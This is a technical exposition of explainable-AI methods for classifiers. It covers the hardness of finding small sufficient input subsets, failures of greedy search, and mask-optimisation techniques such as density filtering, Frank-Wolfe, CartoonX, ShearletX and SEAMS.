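The relevant results use a few standard classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A program can check a given assignment quickly, though finding one that works may take a long search. Satisfiability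 is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. Finding one satisfying assignment, or even a million, doesn't settle this, because the true share might be exactly half or just one assignment more than half.

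An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from a given class in one step. NP^PP contains the problems whose "yes" answers we could check quickly if we had an oracle for PP.

Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) study Boolean circuits, which are classifiers built from AND, OR and NOT gates, and fill the hidden bits with fair coin tosses. They ask whether a given circuit and input have a $\delta$-relevant set of at most $k$ components, meaning that keeping those components preserves the output with probability at least $\delta$. They prove that this problem is NP^PP-complete for every $\delta$ from 1/2 up to but not including 1. The NP part comes from searching for a subset, and the PP part comes from counting the fillings that preserve the output. They leave out $\delta = 1$ because a single filling that changes the output is then enough to rule a subset out, which makes it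 a different kind of check.

The result carries over to neural networks because they can compute the same functions as Boolean circuits. A ReLU neuron outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. For two bits $a$ and $b$, $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ equals $a$ AND $b$, and $\max(0, 1 - a)$ equals NOT $a$. Macdonald and colleagues note that the networks needed for the hardness results can have a constant number of layers and polynomially many neurons.

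To prove that the problem is this hard, Wäldchen and colleagues start from a problem already known to be NP^PP-complete, which is to decide whether the first $k$ variables of a formula can be set so that most settings of the others make it true. In that problem we can choose the values, but an explanation can only keep values that the input already has. So they give each of the $k$ variables a twin. In the input to be explained, the variable is 0 and its twin is 1, so keeping the variable means choosing 0 and keeping the twin means choosing 1. The new circuit evaluates the formula if every variable agrees with its twin. Otherwise its output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which can't tip the majority either way. The rest of the proof moves the threshold from one half to $\delta$ and ensures that keeping other components doesn't help.

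### A margin of error makes scoring easy

Counting is hard only because the probability that a subset preserves the output can be very close to the threshold $\delta$, and in practice we rarely care whether that probability is 0.9 or 0.8999. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore introduce a gap $\gamma$. The algorithm must accept a subset if its probability is at least $\delta$ and reject it if its probability is below $\delta - \gamma$, but may give either answer in between.

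A sampling algorithm can now score a subset. It draws $n$ random fillings, computes the share that preserve the output, and accepts the subset if that share is at least $\delta - \gamma/2$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a wrong answer is at most $e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$. With a gap of 0.1, 220 draws bring it below 1/3, and 1,382 draws bring it below 1 in 1,000, however many components the input has. The scoring problem has therefore moved from PP to BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3.

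For 784 binary pixels and a gap of 0.1, the same inequality shows that one batch of about 109,000 draws, shared by all $2^{784}$ subsets, is enough to judge them all correctly with 95% probability. But we would still have to go through the subsets.

### Turning a formula into a classifier

The search stays hard even when scoring takes a single run of the model. Bassan and colleagues show this with a construction in which every hidden component becomes 0. Take the formula

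$$\varphi = (x_1 \text{ or } x_2) \text{ and } (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or not } x_3),$$

and build the classifier $f = \varphi \text{ or } (x_1 \text{ and } x_2 \text{ and } x_3)$. We want to explain its output for the input (1, 1, 1), which is 1 because of the added conjunction.

If we keep a subset, the classifier receives ones on that subset and zeros elsewhere, so each subset is an assignment to the formula's variables. Keeping only $x_1$ gives (1, 0, 0), which satisfies $\varphi$ and preserves the output. If $\varphi$ had no satisfying assignment, we would have to keep all three components. So an algorithm that always finds a smaller sufficient subset when there is one also solves satisfiability.

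With random filling this no longer works, because a hidden variable is 1 half of the time. If we keep only $x_1$ in the example, the output survives with probability 3/4, which fails a limit of $\delta = 0.9$. Wäldchen and colleagues get around this by copying the variables, and they also make the added conjunction much longer. For a formula $\varphi$ with $r$ variables, their classifier is

$$\Phi(u, v) = \varphi\big(u^{(1)} \wedge \dots \wedge u^{(q)}\big) \;\vee\; (v_1 \wedge \dots \wedge v_M),$$

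where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Each $u^{(j)}$ is a full set of copies of the $r$ variables, and the formula treats a variable as 1 only if all $q$ of its copies are 1. The input to be explained is again all ones. If we hide a variable's copies, they all come up 1 with probability only $2^{-q}$, so a hidden variable is nearly always 0, as in the simpler construction. The long conjunction of $v$'s is an escape route, which guarantees that the original output is 1 whether or not anything satisfies $\varphi$.

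For a formula with three variables and $\delta = 0.9$, five copies of each are enough. Suppose we also add 1,001 escape components:

- **If the formula is satisfiable,** we keep all copies of the variables that are 1 in a satisfying assignment. That takes at most 15 components. Each hidden variable comes up 1 with probability 1/32, so the output survives with probability at least $1 - 3/32$, or about 0.91.
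- **If the formula is unsatisfiable,** the output is 1 only when all 1,001 escape components are 1. Hiding even one of them lowers the probability to 1/2, so the smallest relevant set has 1,001 components.

An algorithm can tell these two cases apart without finding the exact minimum. The classifier has $d = 1{,}016$ components. Suppose an algorithm always returned a size at most $\sqrt{d}$, or about 32, times the minimum. It would return at most 478 for a satisfiable formula and at least 1,001 for an unsatisfiable one, so it would solve satisfiability.

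A proof with a longer escape route shows that even approximating the smallest relevant set is hard. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm always comes within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size unless P = NP. Keeping the whole input already achieves a factor of $d$, so there is almost no room for a better guarantee. Wäldchen and colleagues prove this even with the probability gap, so an algorithm that scores by sampling faces the same limit.

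### When keeping more makes things worse

Keeping another component at its true value can lower the score, as the lender example showed. So when a subset fails, a search can't automatically rule out the smaller subsets inside it. The smallest example of such a drop is $f = x_1 \text{ or } x_2$ at the input (1, 0), where the output is 1. If we keep nothing, the output stays 1 with probability 3/4. If we keep $x_2$, the probability falls to 1/2, because $x_2$ is 0 and only $x_1$ can produce a 1.

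This affects the most common greedy search, which starts from the whole input and drops one component at a time as long as the score stays above $\delta$. Suppose $\delta = 0.7$ and the search tries the two components in order. With only $x_2$ fixed, the score is 1/2, so the search puts $x_1$ back. With only $x_1$ fixed, the score is 1, so the search drops $x_2$ and returns $x_1$, although the empty subset also scores above $\delta$.

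A second pass would fix that example, but even repeated passes can stop before reaching the smallest subset. Suppose a program accepts a form if two fields are both blank or both filled in, and each field has ten equally likely values, one of which is "blank". We want to explain why it accepted a form with two blank fields. If we keep both fields, the program always accepts the form. If we keep one, it accepts only when the other is also blank, which has probability 0.1. If we keep neither, it accepts with probability 0.82. At $\delta = 0.8$, the search can't drop either field alone, although it could drop both at once.

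Building a subset up from nothing has a different weakness, because adding the most helpful component at each step can miss components that help only together. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if $x_1 = x_2$ or if ten other bits are all 1, and the input is all ones. Keeping both $x_1$ and $x_2$ guarantees the output, but keeping only one of them doesn't help. Each of the ten other bits helps a little, so the search adds all ten before it reaches $\delta = 0.9$, even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ would have been enough.

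These examples show why researchers distinguish several kinds of "minimal". A smallest set has the fewest components of any passing set. A subset-minimal set has no smaller passing set inside it. A locally minimal set, like the two blank fields, stops passing if we remove any one component. In the classifier with the matching pair, the ten other bits form a subset-minimal set that isn't a smallest one.

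### Decision trees

In a decision tree, scoring is easy when the features are independent and uniformly distributed. Each filling follows one path from the root to a leaf, and the number of fillings that follow a given path is the product of the numbers of values it allows for each hidden feature. Adding these counts for the paths that end in the right class, then dividing by the total number of fillings, gives the exact probability. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a small tree whose three features have four, four and two possible values. With only the third feature kept, 15 of the 16 fillings preserve the class, so that feature alone passes at $\delta = 0.93$.

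Finding a small sufficient subset can be hard even when each subset is easy to score. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof by Arenas and colleagues that finding even a subset-minimal set for a decision tree is NP-hard under the uniform distribution. Izza and colleagues instead find locally minimal sets in polynomial time by dropping features one at a time. They describe a single pass over the features, which can stop too early, as it did for $x_1$ or $x_2$. Repeating the pass until nothing changes takes at most one pass per feature, so the running time is still polynomial.

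Their method worked well in tests on trees of up to 3,261 nodes, trained on seven public datasets. Depending on the dataset and $\delta$, between 96.4% and 100% of the sets it returned were also subset-minimal. The returned sets averaged at most 0.2 features more than the smallest possible sets, which the researchers found with a constraint solver. The solver took an average of 0.35 to 18 seconds per prediction, while dropping features one by one took about a hundredth of a second or less.

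The experiments also show how much a lower $\delta$ can shorten an explanation. For a spam filter, the smallest sets that guaranteed the prediction had 7.4 features on average, compared with 3.7 at $\delta = 0.95$ and 2.4 at $\delta = 0.9$.

Izza and colleagues extend the approach to other models that permit fast counting, including some decision diagrams. For models where fixing some inputs is easy, they prove that finding locally minimal sets takes polynomial time for every $\delta$ if and only if counting does. Neural networks in general don't permit fast exact counting.

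### Explaining the whole model is easier

The failures of greedy search above all concern a single prediction. Bassan and colleagues ask instead for one subset of components that works well on average over all inputs. For each input, they compute the probability that the output survives when we keep its values on $S$, then average these probabilities over the data. The table does this for $x_1$ or $x_2$ with fair coin tosses:

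| Input | Output | Survival with nothing kept | Survival with $x_2$ kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| average | | 5/8 | 3/4 |

Keeping $x_2$ hurts for the input (1, 0), but gains on the other inputs more than make up for it. Bassan and colleagues prove that this always happens. Take a group of inputs that share their kept values, and suppose that we now also keep a new bit. Let $P_1$ and $P_0$ be the shares of the group in which this bit is 1 and 0, and let $g_1$ and $g_0$ be the probabilities of output 1 in those two parts. For a yes-or-no classifier, the average survival probability in the group rises by

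$$2 P_1 P_0 (g_1 - g_0)^2,$$

which can't be negative. In the table this is $2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times (1 - \tfrac12)^2 = \tfrac18$, the difference between 5/8 and 3/4. They prove the same property, called monotonicity, for any number of classes and any distribution, without assuming that the components are independent.

The proof depends on conditional replacement, though. Suppose two bits are always equal and the model outputs 1 only if they differ. Under marginal replacement, if we keep nothing, we draw both bits from the same row, so the output is always 0, as it is on the real data. If we keep one bit and draw the other separately, the output changes half of the time. So the average can fall under marginal replacement, even though it never does under conditional replacement.

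Because of monotonicity, dropping components one at a time always ends at a subset-minimal set. Scoring is also fast with an empirical distribution, which uses the rows of a fixed dataset in place of all possible inputs. We run the model once on each row, then compare pairs of rows that agree on the kept components. Bassan and colleagues conclude that finding a subset-minimal set for the whole model takes polynomial time for any polynomial-time classifier, including neural networks. This result also holds without independent components.

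The sets it finds may not be very informative. As with RelShap's accidental rules, keeping a column of exact incomes preserves every prediction if no income repeats, even if the model ignores income. There can also be very many subset-minimal sets. For a majority vote among 21 bits, there is a threshold at which all 352,716 groups of 11 bits are subset-minimal.

Bassan and colleagues also prove approximation guarantees for the smallest whole-model sets, but these do require independent components. When components are independent, the average score is supermodular, meaning that adding a component raises the score at least as much when more components are already kept. They give an example with two dependent bits where this fails. For the opposite task of finding a smallest set that changes the output when randomised, they prove that greedy search comes within a factor on the order of $\ln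 |D|$, where $|D|$ is the number of rows. For sufficient sets, the factor has a further term that depends on how much components interact.

Requiring independence in a fixed dataset is very restrictive. If $d$ columns each take at least two values, they can be exactly independent only if the dataset contains every combination of those values, which takes at least $2^d$ rows. Then $\ln |D|$ is at least about $0.69d$, so a bound of that order is little better than the trivial bound of $d$ from keeping everything. Greedy search can also still fail when components interact. For the classifier with the matching pair and the ten other bits, a search that adds whichever component helps most on average keeps all 12 at $\delta = 0.99$, although the pair alone scores 0.999.

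Single predictions don't become tractable in this way. Bassan and colleagues prove that for neural networks and tree ensembles, finding a subset-minimal set for one prediction stays NP-hard under an empirical distribution, even if the dataset has a single row. That row is all zeros, which gives the zero-filling construction described earlier. They also state that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the smallest set within a bounded factor in this setting unless P = NP. Keeping all $d$ components is always sufficient, so for sufficient sets "bounded" has to mean that the factor doesn't grow with $d$. No such factor is possible because, with zero filling, a satisfiable formula needs at most one kept component per variable, while an unsatisfiable one needs the whole long escape route.

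### What this means for trained networks

These hardness results concern the worst case, so they rule out only a fast algorithm that succeeds on every classifier. The classifiers in the proofs are logic puzzles with a thousand-bit alternative way to satisfy them, and nobody would train such a classifier. Wäldchen and colleagues also make this point, noting that people routinely solve non-linear optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. For example, finding a smallest set for decision trees is NP-hard, but the constraint solver averaged no more than about 18 seconds per prediction, even for the largest tree.

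The approximation result also implies little about inputs of a particular size. Ruling out a factor of $d^{0.9}$ for the three-variable formula above would require an escape route with more than 570 billion components. This number is still polynomial because the exponent stays fixed as the formula grows.

The 2019 proofs replace the unfixed inputs with independent fair bits, so they apply to any method guaranteed to work for every replacement distribution. They don't show that the search is hard for photographs with one particular inpainter.

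But we can't assume heuristics do well on ordinary models either. Izza and colleagues compared their exact method with Anchor, a widely used explainer that treats the model as a black box, on the same decision trees. They set Anchor's target probability to 0.95 and gave it uniformly sampled data. For the spam filter, Anchor's explanations had 28 features on average and preserved the class only 65% of the time, while the exact method's locally minimal sets had 3.8 features and preserved it 96.5% of the time. On a chess dataset, Anchor did about as well as the exact method, with 3.6 features and 97.3% for Anchor and 4.0 features and 98.1% for the exact method.

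For a trained network, the smallest sufficient subset is usually unknown, so a heuristic's result cannbe compared with it. If a heuristic returns 50 pixels, about a thousand fresh draws of the other pixels can show that those 50 are sufficient to within a small margin. The smallest sufficient subset then has at most 50 pixels, but it might have only five, and no known method can efficiently rule that out for networks in general.

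## Computing a sparse mask for a neural network

A practical method has to estimate the expected distortion of a candidate mask, then use such estimates to find a better candidate.

### Scoring a mask by sampling

The simplest estimate is a Monte Carlo average. We draw $N$ random fillings, run the network on each obfuscated input $y^{(j)}$, and average the results:

$$\hat D(s) = \frac1N \sum_{j=1}^{N} \tfrac12\big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(y^{(j)})\big)^2.$$

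This estimate is correct on average for any replacement distribution we can sample from, and it needs only the network's outputs. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1/2, so its standard deviation is at most 1/4. The standard error of the average is then at most $1/(4\sqrt N)$, or 0.031 for 64 draws. Lowering this bound to 0.001 takes 62,500 draws.

Rough estimates are good enough for a search that uses fresh draws at every step, because the errors partly cancel over many steps. Kolek and colleagues used 64 draws at each of 2,000 steps, or 128,000 runs of the network for one image. When a search instead compares many masks on the same few draws, the mask with the lowest estimated distortion often scores well partly by chance. Its true distortion is then higher than the estimate, so the final mask needs a check with new draws.

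### Passing a Gaussian through the layers

Macdonald and colleagues avoided sampling in their 2019 method. Expected distortion depends only on the mean and variance of the network's output, so they computed approximations of these two numbers directly. The technique, assumed density filtering, treats the values entering each layer as normally distributed and works through the network one layer at a time:

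1. Compute the mean and covariance of the obfuscated input from the mask.
2. For the layer's weights $W$ and constants $b$, replace the mean $\mu$ by $W\mu + b$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ by $W\Sigma W^\top$.
3. Compute how the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, changes the mean and covariance.
4. Treat the result as normally distributed again, and go on to the next layer.

For step 3, consider one neuron whose value before the ReLU has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\eta = \mu/\sigma$, and let $f$ and $F$ be the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the ReLU, the mean $m$ and variance $v$ are

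$$m = \sigma f(\eta) + \mu F(\eta), \qquad v = \mu\sigma f(\eta) + (\sigma^2 + \mu^2)F(\eta) - m^2.$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, $f(0) = 0.399$ and $F(0) = 1/2$, so the mean is 0.399 and the variance is $0.5 - 0.159 = 0.341$.

The 2019 paper uses the symbol $\sigma$ for both the variance and the standard deviation, so someone implementing the method could confuse them. The check above wouldn't reveal this mistake because both equal 1 there. If the variance is 4, the correct mean after the ReLU is 0.798, but using the variance in place of the standard deviation gives 1.596.

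The formulas for $m$ and $v$ are exact if the neuron's value is normally distributed. Step 4 introduces an error because half of the values in our example are now zero and none are negative, while a normal distribution with the same mean and variance is negative about a quarter of the time. Suppose the next layer passes the value on unchanged and applies another ReLU. The second ReLU has no effect, so the true mean and variance are still 0.399 and 0.341, but the method returns 0.485 and 0.215. The approximation should be better in wide layers, where each neuron adds up many values and the sum is often closer to normal.

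The full covariance matrix is too large to store for most images. For an input with 150,528 components, it has about 22.7 billion entries. Macdonald and colleagues tried two ways around this:

- **Diagonal:** They kept only the variances and treated the neurons in each layer as uncorrelated. This is cheap but can be badly wrong. If two neurons always have the same value, with variance 1, their sum has variance 4 and their difference has variance 0. The diagonal version gives 2 for both.
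- **Low-rank:** They approximated the covariance by $QQ^\top$, where $Q$ has only 30 columns, or about 4.5 million entries for the same input. Each layer multiplies $Q$ by its weights, and the ReLU then multiplies each row by that neuron's $F(\eta)$. This preserves the main correlations, but the ReLU rule is itself approximate. For $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ it gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341.

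In a photograph of a dog, the low-rank version picked out finer details of the face.

Density filtering always gives the same score for the same mask, so it is easy to tell whether a search step has helped. But it needs a rule for every type of layer, and it uses only the mean and covariance of the replacement distribution. A mask therefore gets the same score whether the replacement values are fair coin tosses or normal noise with the same mean and variance, even if the network responds to them very differently.

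### Would another distribution work better?

It's natural to ask whether some family other than the Gaussians would pass through ReLU layers exactly. Macdonald and Wäldchen (2021), in *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions*, proved that no useful family does. They consider families that a fixed number of parameters describes continuously, and ask whether every ReLU layer turns each member into another member. This is possible only if at least one of these conditions holds:

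- every layer has just one neuron
- every distribution in the family is concentrated on finitely many points
- the parametrisation is so irregular that it isn't even locally Lipschitz, meaning that tiny changes in the parameters can change the distribution disproportionately

The proof constructs distributions too complicated for the family to describe. ReLU layers can flatten a distribution onto a line, then bend the line into a chain of $m$ straight segments whose lengths we can choose freely. If we fix the length of the last segment, describing the chain takes $m - 1$ numbers. If the family has $n$ parameters and we choose $m > n + 1$, the parameters cannot describe all the chains unless the parametrisation behaves like a space-filling curve, which covers a whole square using a single number.

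The second condition describes sampling. If we start with 64 points, any layer turns them into at most 64 points, and we can compute exactly where they go. So the only error in Monte Carlo sampling comes from starting with too few points, whereas density filtering introduces a new error at each layer. Replacing the Gaussian with, for example, a mixture of ten Gaussians may reduce that error but can't eliminate it for all networks. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error for any particular network.

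### Following the gradient

Given a way to score masks, Macdonald and colleagues minimise

$$D(s) + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1, \qquad s \in [0,1]^d,$$

by projected gradient descent. Each step moves the mask a little in the direction that lowers the total, then sets any entry below 0 to 0 and any entry above 1 to 1.

The penalty pushes every entry down at the same rate, $\lambda$, so an entry stays above 0 only if raising it would reduce the distortion at least that fast. When the search converges, this rate of reduction is at most $\lambda$ for entries at 0, at least $\lambda$ for entries at 1, and exactly $\lambda$ for those in between. Exact equality is hard to satisfy, which may be part of the reason so many soft masks end up nearly binary.

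At best, the method guarantees a stationary point, where no small change to the mask helps, but this can be far from the best mask. Suppose a model multiplies two components, the input is (1, 1), and hidden components become 0. With both mask entries at $t$, the output is $t^2$, and raising either entry reduces the distortion at a rate of $t(1 - t^2)$. Let $\lambda = 0.1$. If both entries start at 0.2, the rate is 0.192, which is above $\lambda$, so they rise and settle at about 0.95, for a total cost of 0.19. If they start at 0.1, the rate is 0.099, which is below $\lambda$, so they fall to zero and the cost is 0.5.

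The starting point therefore matters. Macdonald and colleagues started every entry at 0.2, while Kolek and colleagues started at 1. Macdonald and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.5$ for handwritten digits and 0.05 for colour photographs, after tuning on one image from each dataset.

Some sizes may also be impossible to produce with any value of $\lambda$. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if two bits are both 1, and we explain its output for (1, 1) using fair coin tosses as replacements. The lowest distortions for zero, one and two kept bits are 3/8, 1/4 and 0. If we allow only whole components, keeping both bits is best when $\lambda$ is below 3/16, and keeping neither is best when it is above. Keeping one bit is never optimal, even though it gives the lowest distortion when we can keep at most one.

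### Setting a budget in advance

Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta avoid the penalty by fixing a budget $k$ and minimising $D(s)$ over all soft masks whose entries add up to at most $k$. They use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the distortion at the current mask $s$.
2. Build a binary mask $v$ that keeps the $k$ components with the most negative gradients, or fewer if fewer than $k$ are negative.
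3. Move part of the way towards it, to $s + \eta(v - s)$, where the step size $\eta$ is between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose there are four components, the budget is 2, every entry of $s$ is 1/2, and the gradient is (−0.5, −0.1, 0.2, −0.3). Then $v$ is (1, 0, 0, 1), and a step of 1/2 gives the mask (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75). Since $s$ and $v$ are both within the budget, any weighted average of them is too, so the algorithm never has to correct a mask that exceeds it.

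This too guarantees only a stationary point, but a few steps can be enough. For one handwritten digit with a budget of 150 pixels, the masks looked the same after 50 steps as after 200.

A mask that works well for one budget may do poorly for another. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta therefore also search for an ordering of the components that gives the lowest average distortion over all budgets. They represent an ordering by a $d \times d$ matrix and relax its entries to values between 0 and 1, much as a soft mask relaxes a subset. Frank-Wolfe has a clear advantage here because no exact projection method exists for these matrices. But each step has to solve an assignment problem, which takes time that grows as $d^3$. This was feasible for 784 pixels but not for 150,528 components. For the larger images, they computed masks for 15 budgets between 2,000 and 50,000 and averaged them, so components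 that appear in many of the masks rank highest.

The budget limits the sum of the entries rather than their number. With $k = 100$, the mask could have 200 entries of 1/2, which is a problem if we want an actual subset.

### How rounding can fail

A network can add up ten components and cap the result at 1 using only a couple of ReLUs. Suppose the input is all ones and hidden components become 0. A mask with 0.1 in every entry gives ten inputs of 0.1, so the output is still 1 and the distortion is zero. The mask's entries add up to 1, so the penalty is the same as for keeping a single component. Rounding every entry to the nearest whole number hides all ten components, so the output falls to 0 and the distortion rises to its maximum of 1/2.

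Keeping the largest entries instead of rounding at 1/2 would work in this case, because any one component is enough. But in general, a soft mask's distortion doesn't bound the distortion of a subset we derive from it, so we have to measure the distortion again after rounding.

Random binary masks avoid this problem in principle. Let each entry be 1 with probability $\theta_i$, independently of the others, and minimise the average

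$$J(\theta) = \mathbb E_{s \sim \mathrm{Ber}(\theta)}\big[D(s) + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1\big].$$

This is a weighted average over subsets, so it can't be lower than the value for the best subset. We can reach that value by setting every $\theta_i$ to 0 or 1. Replacing subsets with probabilities therefore doesn't change the optimum, whereas a soft mask can score better than any subset. The search can still get stuck before it finds that optimum.

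Gradient descent also needs masks that vary smoothly with $\theta$. Kolek and colleagues use the concrete distribution, which draws a uniform random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$s_i = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i} + \log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i}\right]\right), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The temperature $t$ controls how close the entries are to 0 or 1. With $\theta_i = 1/2$ and $t = 1$, only 2% of draws lie within 0.01 of 0 or 1. At $t = 0.1$, the value Kolek and colleagues used for audio, 77% do. The argument about the optimum holds exactly only in the limit as $t$ goes to 0, where the sigmoid becomes a step function and no longer has a useful gradient.

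Greedy search uses only binary masks and needs no gradient. Kolek and colleagues use the version that starts with an empty subset and adds one component at a time, which they call matching pursuit. It guarantees only the best single addition at each step. It is impractical for images because every step tries each remaining component. With 65,536 pixels and 64 draws each, choosing the first pixel takes about 4.2 million runs of the network, 33 times as many as the whole gradient search. Greedy search is better suited to inputs with a few hundred meaningful parts.

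### Pixels or wavelets?

The same algorithms work if the mask acts on another representation of the input. CartoonX, the method in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, hides an image's wavelet coefficients. It draws replacement noise separately for each scale, using the mean and standard deviation of the image's coefficients at that scale, because coarse coefficients are typically much larger than fine ones. To show the result, it multiplies the mask by the wavelet coefficients of a greyscale copy of the image and converts the product back to an image.

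Kolek and colleagues compared CartoonX with pixel masks on ImageNet photographs. The classifier was MobileNetV3-Small, a compact network with 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet. Both searches used 64 noise samples and 2,000 steps. For a photograph of a duck, the pixel mask kept the lower part of the bird and scattered lines in the water. CartoonX's wavelet mask showed more clearly that the water was part of the evidence. Neither mask kept the head. For an aeroplane, both masks suggested that the wings mattered less than the fuselage.

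In a CartoonX picture, sharp detail is more likely to be relevant than blurry areas, because blurry areas take few wavelet coefficients to represent. A black area may also be relevant if it was already black in the original image.

The most interesting examples are mistakes. MobileNetV3-Small labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture the dog looks like a baby. It labelled a dog on a leopard-patterned armchair as "Egyptian cat", and in the CartoonX picture the dog's head is joined to parts of the chair that resemble a cat's body. These explanations are plausible, but they depend on a person recognising a shape in a simplified picture. One could test the second by changing the armchair's pattern and running the classifier again.

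CartoonX also did well in a quantitative test on 100 random ImageNet images. Its distortion fell faster than that of the other methods as it kept more of its top-ranked coefficients, at least while the kept share was small. But a percentage of wavelet coefficients isn't comparable to a percentage of pixels. In a 256 by 256 image with five scales, roughly 256 of the 65,536 coefficients, or 0.4%, describe a 16 by 16 thumbnail of the whole picture. The paper points out that random wavelet coefficients are not inherently more efficient than random pixels. This doesn't make the percentages comparable, because a random 0.4% of the coefficients would include only about one of those 256. Keeping the coarsest coefficients would be a more demanding baseline.

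With 16 noise samples instead of 64, CartoonX took 45 seconds per image and the pixel mask took 34 seconds. Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, took half a second.

### When the mask draws its own edges

Fong and Vedaldi's search produced marks in the sky that weren't in the photograph, and later methods mostly prevented this by forcing masks to be smooth. A smooth mask can't separate fine details that lie close together, such as the strings of a harp and the child playing it. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) proposes ShearletX, which drops the smoothness requirement and masks shearlet coefficients. Shearlets are similar to wavelets but are elongated and come in many orientations, so describing an edge takes fewer shearlets than wavelets.

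ShearletX maximises the average probability of the predicted class, minus a penalty on the mask and a second penalty on the total brightness of the picture that remains. The second penalty removes the ambiguous blurry areas that CartoonX leaves. Adding this penalty to CartoonX without switching to shearlets gives WaveletX.

A pixel mask can create false edges. For example, if a patch of sky has a brightness of 0.8 everywhere and the mask is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, the masked picture has a sharp edge in the middle. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues show a picture of a barn in which an unconstrained pixel mask created the outlines of an artificial barn. The classifier still labelled the masked picture a barn, but the outlines didn't explain why it had recognised the real one.

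They prove that masking shearlet coefficients can't create an edge in a continuous image. Where there is an edge, the coefficients in its direction shrink slowly from coarse to fine scales, and where there is none, they shrink very fast. Masking multiplies the coefficients by numbers between 0 and 1, which can't make them shrink more slowly. A similar result holds for wavelets.

Real images have a finite resolution, so the researchers also measured the effect with a hallucination score, which is the number of edge pixels in the explanation that weren't in the original, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. If a picture has 1,000 edge pixels and the explanation adds 200, the score is 0.2. On 500 ImageNet photographs, unconstrained pixel masks had extremely high scores and smooth masks had scores near zero. ShearletX and WaveletX scored somewhat higher than the smooth masks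 on average, but far lower than the worst unconstrained masks.

They also scored each explanation by dividing the share of the class probability it retained by the share of the image's information it retained. ShearletX scored higher than smooth masks with all three measures of information. But unconstrained pixel masks scored highest with one of them, so the artefacts that ShearletX is meant to avoid can raise the score.

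The theorem covers the final picture that a person sees. During the search, the classifier receives a different picture, in which noise replaces the hidden coefficients and adds many new edges. Removing real edges can also leave a misleading shape. For a photograph of clothes hangers that a classifier had mislabelled, ShearletX showed a crab. The classifier may have responded to this shape, but the absence of new edges doesn't prove that it did. ShearletX is also about five times slower than smooth pixel masks.

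### A budget that adjusts itself

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies the approach to newer vision networks with a method called SEAMS. It gives each pixel a positive number, divides by the average, multiplies by a budget $\alpha$, and caps the result at 1, so raising one pixel's number lowers the others' share. The search adjusts the pixel numbers and $\alpha$ together, with a penalty on $\alpha$. Running 2,000 steps takes about 40 seconds per image.

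The method can preserve a class probability or a network's internal description of the image. When the target was the class probability, masks for the same network from five random seeds had a correlation of about 0.84. Masks for a vision transformer and a convolutional network had a correlation of only 0.27, so the two networks seem to need different pixels. The agreement between seeds shows that random draws have little effect, but every search starts from the same uniform mask, and a different starting mask might lead to a different result.

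The filling is also a problem. It mixes a heavily distorted copy of the image with a blurred one, with weights $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$ respectively in fully hidden areas. When the search lowers $\alpha$ to make the mask smaller, it also makes the filling more like the original. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the hidden area is 90% blurred original, and a classifier can often recognise a subject from a blur. According to the paper, its masks are sufficient only together with this filling.

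SEAMS was also run with the same settings on a private set of retinal photographs from infants with retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retina's blood vessels. The masks followed the course, width and twisting of the vessels and marked the border where the vessels stop. These are medically sensible places to look, which is encouraging, but the blurred remainder may still have supplied some of the evidence.

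### Magnitude or phase?

Heiß and colleagues studied a network that identifies instruments from short recordings of single notes in the NSynth dataset. They described each recording by the magnitude and phase of its frequencies between 20 and 8,000 hertz, and filled hidden values with an inpainter. The search used one mask probability for each frequency's magnitude and another for its phase. For a guitar note, it kept the range from 30 to 60 hertz, where only the guitars in the dataset have that low-frequency pattern. For a bass note, it kept the range from 100 to 230 hertz. Some almost silent frequencies also mattered, so the absence of sound can be evidence.

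They then reduced the mask to two entries, one for all magnitudes and one for all phases, and optimised it over every recording of an instrument. The table shows the probability of keeping each.

| Instruments | Magnitude | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| guitar, keyboard, flute, reed | 0 to 0.136 | 0.999 to 1 |
| organ, brass, bass, vocal | 0.829 to 1 | 1 |
| string | 1 | 0 |
| mallet | 0.005 | 0.217 |

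Heiß and colleagues conclude that the network identifies most instruments largely by phase. But the numbers are not percentages of importance. The average loss is linear in each probability when the other is fixed, so the best value is 0 or 1 unless there is a tie. The organ's 0.829 for magnitude therefore suggests a near tie, an unfinished search or an effect of the concrete distribution.

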